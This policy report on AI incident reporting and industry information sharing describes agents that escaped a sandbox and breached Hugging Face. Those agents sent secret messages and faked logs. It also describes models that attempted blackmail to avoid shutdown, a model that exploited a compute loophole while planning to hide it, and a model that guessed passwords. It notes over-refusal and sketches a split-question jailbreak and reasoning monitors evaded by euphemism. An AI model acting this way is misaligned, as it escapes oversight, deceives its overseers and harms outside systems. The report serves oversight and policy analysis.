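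By December 6, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations would cover the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins at three other organizations that Anthropic disclosed in July.

#### Whether research is exempt

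Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because they happened during research. The argument has a solid basis in the text. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used only for such work from the definition of a general-purpose model. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released.

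The exemption in Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act may not cover the breach by OpenAI's agents. Recital 115 says that providers should report a serious incident if "the development or use of the model" causes one, and the voluntary code of practice covers a model's entire life. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and can't override its articles. Article 2(8) itself excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. OpenAI's agents did end up in the real world, though the Act's definition of such testing seems to cover planned trials and not an accidental escape. The exemption is also harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market.

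The outcome will affect more than these two companies, because developers often run their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with the safeguards off. If the exemption covers accidents during that period, the EU's reporting duty won't apply when the risk of an escape may be highest.

The Hugging Face breach happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the Commission may find it easier to penalize a company for giving an incomplete answer in the autumn than for the breach itself.

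The Commission considers that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI notified the authorities about the hacks and may now face an investigation anyway. The hacks were public, so the Commission would probably have looked into them even if OpenAI hadn't reported them. But a developer may still hesitate to report an incident that nobody else knows about.

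### GovAI's recommendations and the risk of too many reports

In a policy brief published on September 18, 2026, GovAI's Zaheed Kara argues that the laws leave gaps at each stage. A company may not have to report a serious safety failure. If it does report one, nobody independent has to investigate, and other developers may never hear what went wrong. The brief makes seven recommendations, some of which have partial counterparts in existing rules:

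| GovAI's recommendation | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | The EU code asks for near-miss data only when it is connected to a serious incident |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | All three regimes include some of these, but lawyers dispute the EU's reach |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | None |
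| Make it possible to trace agents to their developers more reliably | None in the reporting rules |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The EU code requires companies to keep incident documentation for at least five years |
| Pilot safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports | The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission, but this isn't immunity |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | EU reports must describe corrective measures, but developers don't have to share lessons with one another |

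The first two recommendations conflict most directly with the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad reporting triggers would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. The number of reports could be a problem for a small state office, especially if each were due within 72 hours.

But the Hugging Face breach was not trivial, and California's officials said the law did not require a report. A rule requiring reports of unauthorized access to an outsider's systems would have covered it without covering every failed attempt to leave a sandbox. The Forum's warning is a much better argument against requiring a separate report for every near-miss than against lowering California's threshold.

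To handle the smaller cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports for a wide range of events and demanding reports for a narrow one, and letting companies combine and anonymize some of the information. California could use its quarterly summaries for this by asking for the number of near-misses, the criteria used to count them and the number of runs. Officials could then see a rising rate without reading thousands of transcripts. This wouldn't resolve the Forum's other worry, that companies will say less when a disclosure could have legal consequences. GovAI's safe harbor is meant to solve that problem.

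Lawmakers would also need to agree on what a near-miss is. The EU code defines it as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't, and a serious incident usually involves harm. Under the US agencies' guidance, a control incident doesn't have to harm anyone. An agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing further might therefore count as a near-miss under the EU code but a control incident under the US guidance.

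Better definitions won't help developers report incidents they never notice. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that when anyone can download and run a model, its developer may not see what goes wrong. They would extend reporting to the other companies involved in deploying the model, and judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used in training. The German wiki shows that developers can also miss what their own agents do, even though the EU code already calls for companies to search police reports, the media, social media posts and research papers for incidents, and to tell outsiders how to report one.

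## Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to officials, but none requires them to warn rivals. The Frontier Model Forum runs the main standing channel for such warnings. In March 2025, its member companies agreed to confidentially share certain information about the risks of their most advanced models. They appear to use the channel mostly to warn one another about attackers. It is much less clear whether they also use it to disclose misbehavior by their own models.

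### The companies behind the exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. These six were still its only members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a board of its members' representatives oversees the Forum. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, four of them with jobs in policy or external affairs, and revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. The founders also planned an advisory board with people from a range of backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but oversight rests with the companies' board, so the companies that decide what to share also supervise the organization that describes the results.

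### Contents of the agreement

The agreement is voluntary. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the terms of membership, though all six members have signed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out the three categories of information that the agreement covers.

"Vulnerabilities" are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model, and data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data. "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or access it without authorization. A company might, for example, share signs of a particular attacker. "Capabilities of concern" include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

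The Frontier Model Forum deliberately limits its information-sharing agreement to key risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber threats (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, March 2025). The Forum argues that this narrow scope brings together the teams who can fix a problem and gives them information they can use.

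In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine ways a recipient may use what it learns, all of which must serve safety or security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change training to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
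| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot anomalous behavior, intrusions or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

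These terms rule out commercial uses, so a company that learned of a flaw in a rival's model couldn't mention it in a sales pitch or use it to time a launch. The limits on training would be harder to enforce. A set of realistic tasks in which agents had misbehaved could help a rival train safer agents, but training on them might also make those agents more capable.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the text. Outsiders can't tell whether every member receives every item, whether a company can submit items anonymously, or what happens to a company that misuses them. They also don't know whether a recipient may pass a warning on to a government. If a member learned through the exchange that a rival's unreleased model kept disabling its monitoring, the member might want to tell CAISI, but none of the nine uses clearly covers that.

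### One item's route through the exchange

Suppose a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak in which a model answers a forbidden question if the user splits it into harmless-looking parts. The company can choose to share the method through the Forum's confidential system with people who work on safeguards at other companies. They try it on their own models, which counts as model evaluation. If it works, they adjust their filters, which counts as improving safeguards. The Forum's summaries describe no obligation to tell the first company the results.

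Before the agreement, the Forum took the simpler step of notifying researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The findings were already public, so the benefit was in getting them to the right people.

A misbehavior finding would be harder to pass along than a jailbreak, which a rival can paste into its own model and test within minutes. The rival would need to recreate the task, the tools and the systems around the agent to learn whether its own agents would also guess passwords when locked out of a service, as an early version of Claude Opus 5 did.

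Those details may be trade secrets. A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so it needs firm confidentiality terms before sharing one with a competitor. It could cut the sensitive parts from a transcript, but each cut makes the finding harder to reproduce.

### Why competition law matters

Companies have to be careful about exchanging information with rivals because doing so can help them avoid competing. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies can violate it without explicitly agreeing on prices. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had given one another price information on request. The market had relatively few sellers, and the Court found that the exchange had stabilized prices.

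Few companies sell frontier models, so a similar concern applies. A misbehavior finding can reveal that a new model exists, how capable it is, and that its developer may have to delay its release. A rival that learned of the delay might take longer over its own safety tests, but it might also feel less pressure to cut its prices.

The legal risk grows if companies go beyond exchanging facts and agree on what to do. If all six members promised to hold back any agent that had escaped a sandbox, a court could treat the promise as an agreement among competitors to limit supply. Safety might not be a valid defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers justify its ban on competitive bidding on public safety grounds.

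Security information poses less of an antitrust problem. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns, partly because the information tends to be technical and doesn't involve prices or business plans. A jailbreak or an attacker's internet address fits that description well, but a transcript from an unannounced model fits it less well.

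The Forum's permitted uses probably help here, since they give the exchange a clear safety purpose and exclude marketing and sales. But Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export control law.

Export controls could limit sharing between developers. Google DeepMind is based in London, and US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Under a restriction like the one on Anthropic's models in June, a developer might need a license to send technical details of its own model's misbehavior to a rival's foreign staff.

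### Results so far

The Frontier Model Forum says the exchange works, and its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how to exploit a software flaw might come from a defender or a criminal. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

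In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not name any flaw that one company had fixed because of another's warning, and neither account gives the number of items shared or of companies that contributed. The description could fit either a steady exchange among all six members or one large collection of jailbreaks from a single company. The Forum doesn't cite any outside review.

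One independent test shows that members' safeguards still differ widely. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google had been part of the exchange for more than a year, but members don't have to build defenses against the attacks they hear about. The exchange may still have helped, because Gemini's safeguards might have been even weaker without it.

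#### Cooperation against copying

The most specific outside report of companies using the exchange concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service.

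This cooperation fits the "threats" category if extracting a model's outputs against its terms counts as unauthorized access. Meserole presents such copying as a safety problem because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but even without it the companies would have a strong reason to fight copying, to protect their businesses.

Antitrust law could become a problem if the Forum's members went on to jointly refuse service to particular customers or competitors. Meserole said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", so lawyers may also have some reservations about sharing information on distillation.

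#### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The method, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, combines four scores: how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The Forum is accepting public comments until December 21 and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

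Developers could use a similar scale for misbehavior, since the US agencies' guidance on control incidents doesn't include one. They couldn't reuse the Forum's scores unchanged, because three of them describe what an attacker gains or how easily an attacker could use the method. A scale for misbehavior would need to cover how often the model misbehaved, what it had access to, and whether it tried to hide what it had done.

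### Whether misbehavior fits

None of the three categories explicitly includes a model acting against its developer. The closest is "model autonomy", one of the Forum's examples of a capability of concern. But a developer could report that its model can work alone for a day without disclosing that the model evaded a monitor for part of that time.

The Forum's other documents also treat autonomy mainly as an ability. In a 2025 technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities, the Forum lists autonomous AI research among the usual subjects and adds that "some developers" also test whether models can deceive people and undermine control. The Forum's slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop don't include model autonomy among their examples, though that may only be because slides are short.

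The Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on interpretation. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the company says its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Some of those actions would fit the exchange better than others:

| What the models did | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Capabilities of concern (hacking) | Well, but only as evidence of ability |
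| Exploited an unknown flaw in an internal software service | Vulnerabilities | Poorly, because the flaw wasn't in a model |
| Sent one another secret messages | Capabilities of concern (autonomy) | Arguably |
| Faked parts of their activity logs | Capabilities of concern (autonomy) or vulnerabilities | Arguably |

Read broadly, "vulnerabilities" could include the last two, since a tendency to fake logs is a weakness that compromises a model's safety. However, the Forum's examples in that category all involve someone attacking or manipulating the model. A company could probably justify sharing such a finding, but it could just as easily say the agreement didn't cover it.

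The agreement's permitted uses fit misbehavior findings better than its list of categories does. A recipient could use a finding about faked logs to design tests, improve monitoring or change how it trains its models. Adding misbehavior to the list would therefore take only a small change to the agreement, although submitting findings would still be voluntary.

Forum members have less reason to share findings about misbehavior than information about attacks. Every member benefits when the others help to stop a common jailbreak or a company that copies models. A company that reports misbehavior gives its competitors an unflattering account of its own product, and they get most of the immediate benefit. The reporting company gains only if the others share their findings too.

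After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, as Matias and Zhang point out. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its old transcripts. OpenAI also shared the lessons publicly through its blog and a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, according to its technical report. A confidential warning when OpenAI first detected irregular activity in May might have started the search for similar incidents two months earlier, if OpenAI had understood by then what it was seeing.

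### Who is left out

In June 2026 the Forum's members did not include xAI, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, or any Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires companies to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of taking safety seriously, and are willing to contribute. These conditions are sensible for a group that exchanges attack methods, but they could exclude a careless developer, which might need the warnings most and have the most misbehavior to report.

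Outside researchers are in an even weaker position. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute how serious the problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave, who co-wrote it, has better access than most outside researchers because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. A researcher who told one company about a problem common to several models would have to rely on that company to tell the other developers.

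The companies and agencies whose systems an agent enters are usually not members of the Forum either. Hugging Face was not a member in July, nor were the Philadelphia police or the State Department. These organizations need direct notice from the developer, which the Forum's agreement doesn't provide for.

### Candor and the duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum worries that reporting duties will make companies "rationally limit what they share." This is plausible under New York's law, because its 72-hour deadline can start before a developer is certain what happened. Suppose an engineer tells colleagues at rival companies on Monday that an agent seems to have deceived its monitors in a dangerous way, and the engineer's company files a report a week later. The state could use the Monday conversation as evidence that the report was late.

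Recipients face a similar problem. If the warning prompts one of them to search its own logs and it finds the same behavior, its own deadline starts. Lawyers at both companies might therefore prefer that their engineers not share such warnings.

The argument for protection is strongest when a finding is early and uncertain. Once an event meets the legal definition of an incident, the company has to report it whether or not it tells its rivals. A law could protect the conversation and still require the company to report the event, for instance by barring officials from using records of the exchange to prove when the company learned of it. The Forum's advice doesn't cover this detail. If the protection also covered the underlying facts, a company could submit an embarrassing finding to the exchange partly to keep it from regulators.

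Even a narrow protection could leave officials knowing less than the companies they oversee. All six members might learn that agents are getting better at faking their logs, while California's emergency office receives no reports because no single case meets its threshold. The Forum is well placed to notice such a pattern and could tell regulators how many findings of each type its members submitted, without naming anyone. Officials who saw a sudden rise would know what to ask about. At the NIST workshop, however, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

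The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, since a hurried report may get the cause wrong. This is a fair objection to a rule that requires a full explanation within days, but a weaker one to the EU code, which lets companies submit their final analysis later.

### Plans for new participants

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also planned to set up secure channels with governments "as needed" and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May, it was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

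Admitting more companies would spread warnings further, but each new participant could also leak them. Chinese developers are unlikely to join soon, because the American companies already use the exchange to stop some of them from copying American models. Yet a warning that a common training method makes agents deceptive would be as useful to Chinese developers as to American ones.

A government tester could help companies understand a finding and compare it with results from other models, but the same government may regulate those companies or restrict their exports. Meserole wants officials to say when information that companies share voluntarily might become public. He also recommends strengthening existing channels, such as developers' arrangements with CAISI, before creating new ones. That would be faster, but nothing published about the Forum or the CAISI arrangements requires a company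 to share its own misbehavior findings.

According to its annual report, the Forum has proposed dividing information about tests of biological abilities into three tiers, with some made public, some shared only with trusted experts, and some kept within companies. If the same approach were applied to a sandbox escape, the public might learn that it happened and how often, while only trusted experts would learn the exact route until the developer had closed it.

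The draft incident-report exchange that Axios described would be a more direct channel for misbehavior findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Some developers have gone beyond exchanging information and tested one another's models.

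## Rival developers testing each other's models and planning a joint body

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI developers. Since then, the two companies have joined Google in planning a standards body, which could organize such tests or receive the findings.

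### The 2025 exercise

Each company tested models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI used Claude through a public API, the interface for outside programmers, so it could not see Anthropic's training runs or how Anthropic's staff used Claude.

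OpenAI tested whether Claude obeyed its instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed. The scheming tests, which are the most relevant to misbehavior, used 13 scenarios that OpenAI had built with Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models. In one, an agent can get access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would bring a much better result. In another, the agent gets an impossible programming task and can falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times on each model, for a total of 1,300 runs per model.

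Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated interactions to see how the models behaved in long conversations and unusual settings. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

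| Behavior | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly |
| Revealing a secret password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 had perfect scores |
| Making up facts | OpenAI | Claude models made few errors but refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made up more |
| Blackmail to avoid replacement or shutdown | Anthropic | Every model tried it when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |
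| Reporting its operator's crimes without being asked | Anthropic | Every model did so occasionally, Opus 4 slightly more than the others |
| Helping with drug synthesis, bioweapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Agreeing with a user's delusions | Anthropic | Most common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |

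Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the tests found no serious misalignment but raised clear concerns. Several concerns, such as the help with drug synthesis, involved misuse. The blackmail was misbehavior, but it happened in artificial situations designed to tempt the models. Both companies have since released much more capable models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

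OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even as it misled someone. In one scenario with a fixed computing quota, Opus 4 used a loophole to get more and, when confronted, planned in its reasoning to explain the change "without directly admitting to config manipulation". This observation may stay useful longer than OpenAI's others, because companies read their models' reasoning to catch deception, and a monitor that works on o3 could miss a model that uses euphemisms. Researchers who are used to one company's models are well placed to notice such differences in another's.

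#### The private exchange and later tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on the same day, but OpenAI's report already discussed what the company had learned from Anthropic's tests. OpenAI must have seen at least some of the results in advance. It did not describe the terms of this exchange, such as how long each side had to respond or whether either could ask for changes.

A private period before publication is useful because the model's owner can tell the tester if the model was set up wrongly. It also gives the owner time to prepare a defense. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in early August, so it could answer several of Anthropic's criticisms by saying that the new model did better.

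OpenAI suggested common tools and standards to make "future iterations even easier". Anthropic has continued to study other companies' models, and in July 2026 it published four case studies on its *Alignment Science Blog* in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. This kind of research on a rival's public models doesn't require a reciprocal deal, so the case studies don't establish whether the two companies have held a second round of testing.

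### What a rival can and cannot find

When a company describes its own misbehavior findings to a rival, it can share only what it has noticed, and it chooses the examples. If the rival runs the tests itself, it picks the scenarios and knows how many runs it took to produce each failure. The rival also has all the results, so the company can't present only ten well-understood cases out of thousands.

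The tester may also examine areas that the owner neglected. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality, which OpenAI described as specialized areas beyond its usual priorities. However, OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. If so, the tests mostly confirmed known problems, though a company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about them.

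The biggest limit of the 2025 exercise was that it covered only released models. A repeat would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A rival would also have missed the secret messages and faked logs from that breach, which were in OpenAI's own records. Testing can show what a model tends to do in a given situation, but finding out what it has done inside the company requires the developer's records.

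#### Choosing and scoring the tests

Both companies mostly used tests they had developed for their own models. OpenAI had designed almost all of its scheming scenarios to make its smaller reasoning models fail, which could make its own models look worse than Claude. But a company can also train its models to avoid the failures that its tests detect, which would make them look better. OpenAI found that the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate, and it warned against sweeping conclusions.

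On one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly lower scores than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the errors, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of the gap. The grader often marked an answer as a failure when the model had politely steered the user toward something harmless instead of flatly refusing, and it did this more often with the Claude models. OpenAI published the correction even though the uncorrected scores favored its own models.

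Anthropic's tests had similar weaknesses. It used Claude models to summarize and score much of the material, which could have introduced bias. Its test setup didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practices and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of its tests also required supplying the first words of a model's answer, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

#### Access and commercial risk

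The company that owns the models decides which ones to offer, which filters to relax, which features to open and when to end the access. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked access shortly after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. The dispute may have been unrelated to the safety tests, but a company that fears a bad result could cut off a tester in the same way.

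A rival that can send a model thousands of prompts with fewer filters could train its own model on the answers or use the failures to win customers, so the owner has good reason to be careful. The tester also takes a risk, because its prompts reveal what it looks for and the owner could train its next model to pass its tests. Anthropic released its evaluation materials publicly, which lets people outside the two companies check and reuse the tests but also makes it easier to train models to pass them.

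A mutual arrangement could also make both sides lenient, since each has embarrassing results about the other. The 2025 reports, which included unflattering findings about both companies' models, show no sign of this. But the stakes were fairly low, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had a replacement ready. Finding serious misbehavior in a rival's unreleased model a week before launch would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

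### Plans for a standards body

A permanent organization could take some of these decisions away from individual companies. OpenAI said on September 15, 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and in July called for a US organization that would test the most powerful models before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, so that the organization could hire skilled staff and afford the computing power for large-scale tests.

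Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies were in talks before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. On September 24, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

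#### Functions and people

The fullest public account of the plan is 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which was written for a Chinese financial news site and draws on The Information's reporting. The body would support third-party testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out what developers must do to meet their existing voluntary safety commitments, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

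The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work, but the group had not decided how to divide the testing.

The possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The group was also considering two people as scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The group had not formally approached everyone on the list, so the list is weak evidence of who will run the body.

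Few people have the right expertise and no ties to the companies or their testers, as the last two names illustrate. METR would have an interest in any standards the body sets for outside evaluators, and an adviser on the OpenAI Foundation's board would have an interest in how the body treats OpenAI. Both people could step aside from particular decisions or give up their other posts, but the body would need rules for this before it handled a confidential finding.

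#### Independence from government

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan says the plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 says that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

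So the proposed body is independent of government partly because the government was reluctant to take part. If the White House changed its mind, the companies could presumably add the federal oversight they first asked for.

#### Overlap with the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's main tasks already include supporting standards and information sharing. The new body would differ mainly in its power to assess a company, through accredited auditors or its own tests. The Forum's agreement lets members warn one another but assigns nobody to check what they leave out.

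One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution. The doubt is reasonable, because the Forum could have added misbehavior to its agreement, or commissioned tests of its members' models, without a new body.

### What the body could demand

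None of the reported functions clearly includes receiving misbehavior findings. Setting rules for incident reports could mean writing a standard form for companies to send to governments, or it could mean collecting and comparing the reports, which would be much more useful for spotting a pattern across companies. If the body ran its own tests, it would produce findings the developer had never seen, and it would need a policy on when to share them with regulators, other members and the public.

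The companies have chosen to model the joint body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private organization, but its authority comes from the law. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to it. It can demand a member's records, impose fines and bar people from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

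The AI body would be structured like FINRA but lack its legal powers. Its standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and the companies have not said how it would enforce them. A developer could leave the body and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business.

Members could give the body some power by contract. They might agree to keep certain logs, hand them over on request, admit auditors and pay a penalty for hiding an incident. A court could enforce these terms while a company remained a member. Large customers or insurers might also insist on membership, which would make leaving expensive. An agreement to delay a rival's release would be riskier because antitrust law limits what competitors may decide together.

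### Members policing themselves

Self-regulation has practical advantages. The companies have the staff and computing power that large tests require, and they could start without waiting for Congress. A developer might also be more open with a technical organization than with a government that could sue it or restrict its exports. An industry-funded tester is more attractive because CAISI, the government's own tester, has a small budget and frequent changes of leadership.

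The body might be lenient with its members, because they would pay for it, help choose its leaders and write the rules it applied to them. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Leniency would be particularly hard to detect if findings were confidential, because outsiders would see neither the misbehavior nor the body's response. The members would also share an interest in keeping quiet about a problem that affected all their models.

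Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said the real dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with them, but his concern has some basis in the reported plan. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of assessments and could later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

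The body could fail in both ways at once, by setting costly entry requirements for small competitors while treating its founders' incidents leniently. Outside directors would help, and so would requiring the body to publish the number and type of findings it receives from each member. A duty to pass the most serious cases to a regulator would help more, but it would weaken the promise of confidentiality that might persuade companies to report.

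Independent auditors could check some of this, but the companies may hire them before the body is ready to certify them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord, including all three founders, agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

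## Confidential reporting in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Pilots and nuclear plant operators in the United States have reported safety problems in confidence for more than four decades. Companies that share cybersecurity warnings have had special legal protection for most of the past 11 years. The three systems differ in who learns of a problem and what makes people fix it.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity |
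|---|---|---|---|
| System | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Exchanges protected by a 2015 law |
| Who reports | Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | Plant operators and INPO's own evaluators | Companies and government agencies |
| Recipient | NASA | INPO | Other companies and the government |
| Protection | Anonymity, and often no penalty for an honest mistake | Secrecy from the public | Protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public-records requests |
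| Who sees the result | Anyone, with the names removed | Member companies, one insurer and federal inspectors | Participants |
| What forces a repair | The aviation regulator | Other operators, insurers and the nuclear regulator | Nothing in the law |

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. When it set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975, the FAA recognized that these powers would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no authority over pilots, to receive the reports.

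The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots can report mistakes to NASA confidentially. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, fills in a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. NASA can use these details to ask for more information. It then date-stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA says NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

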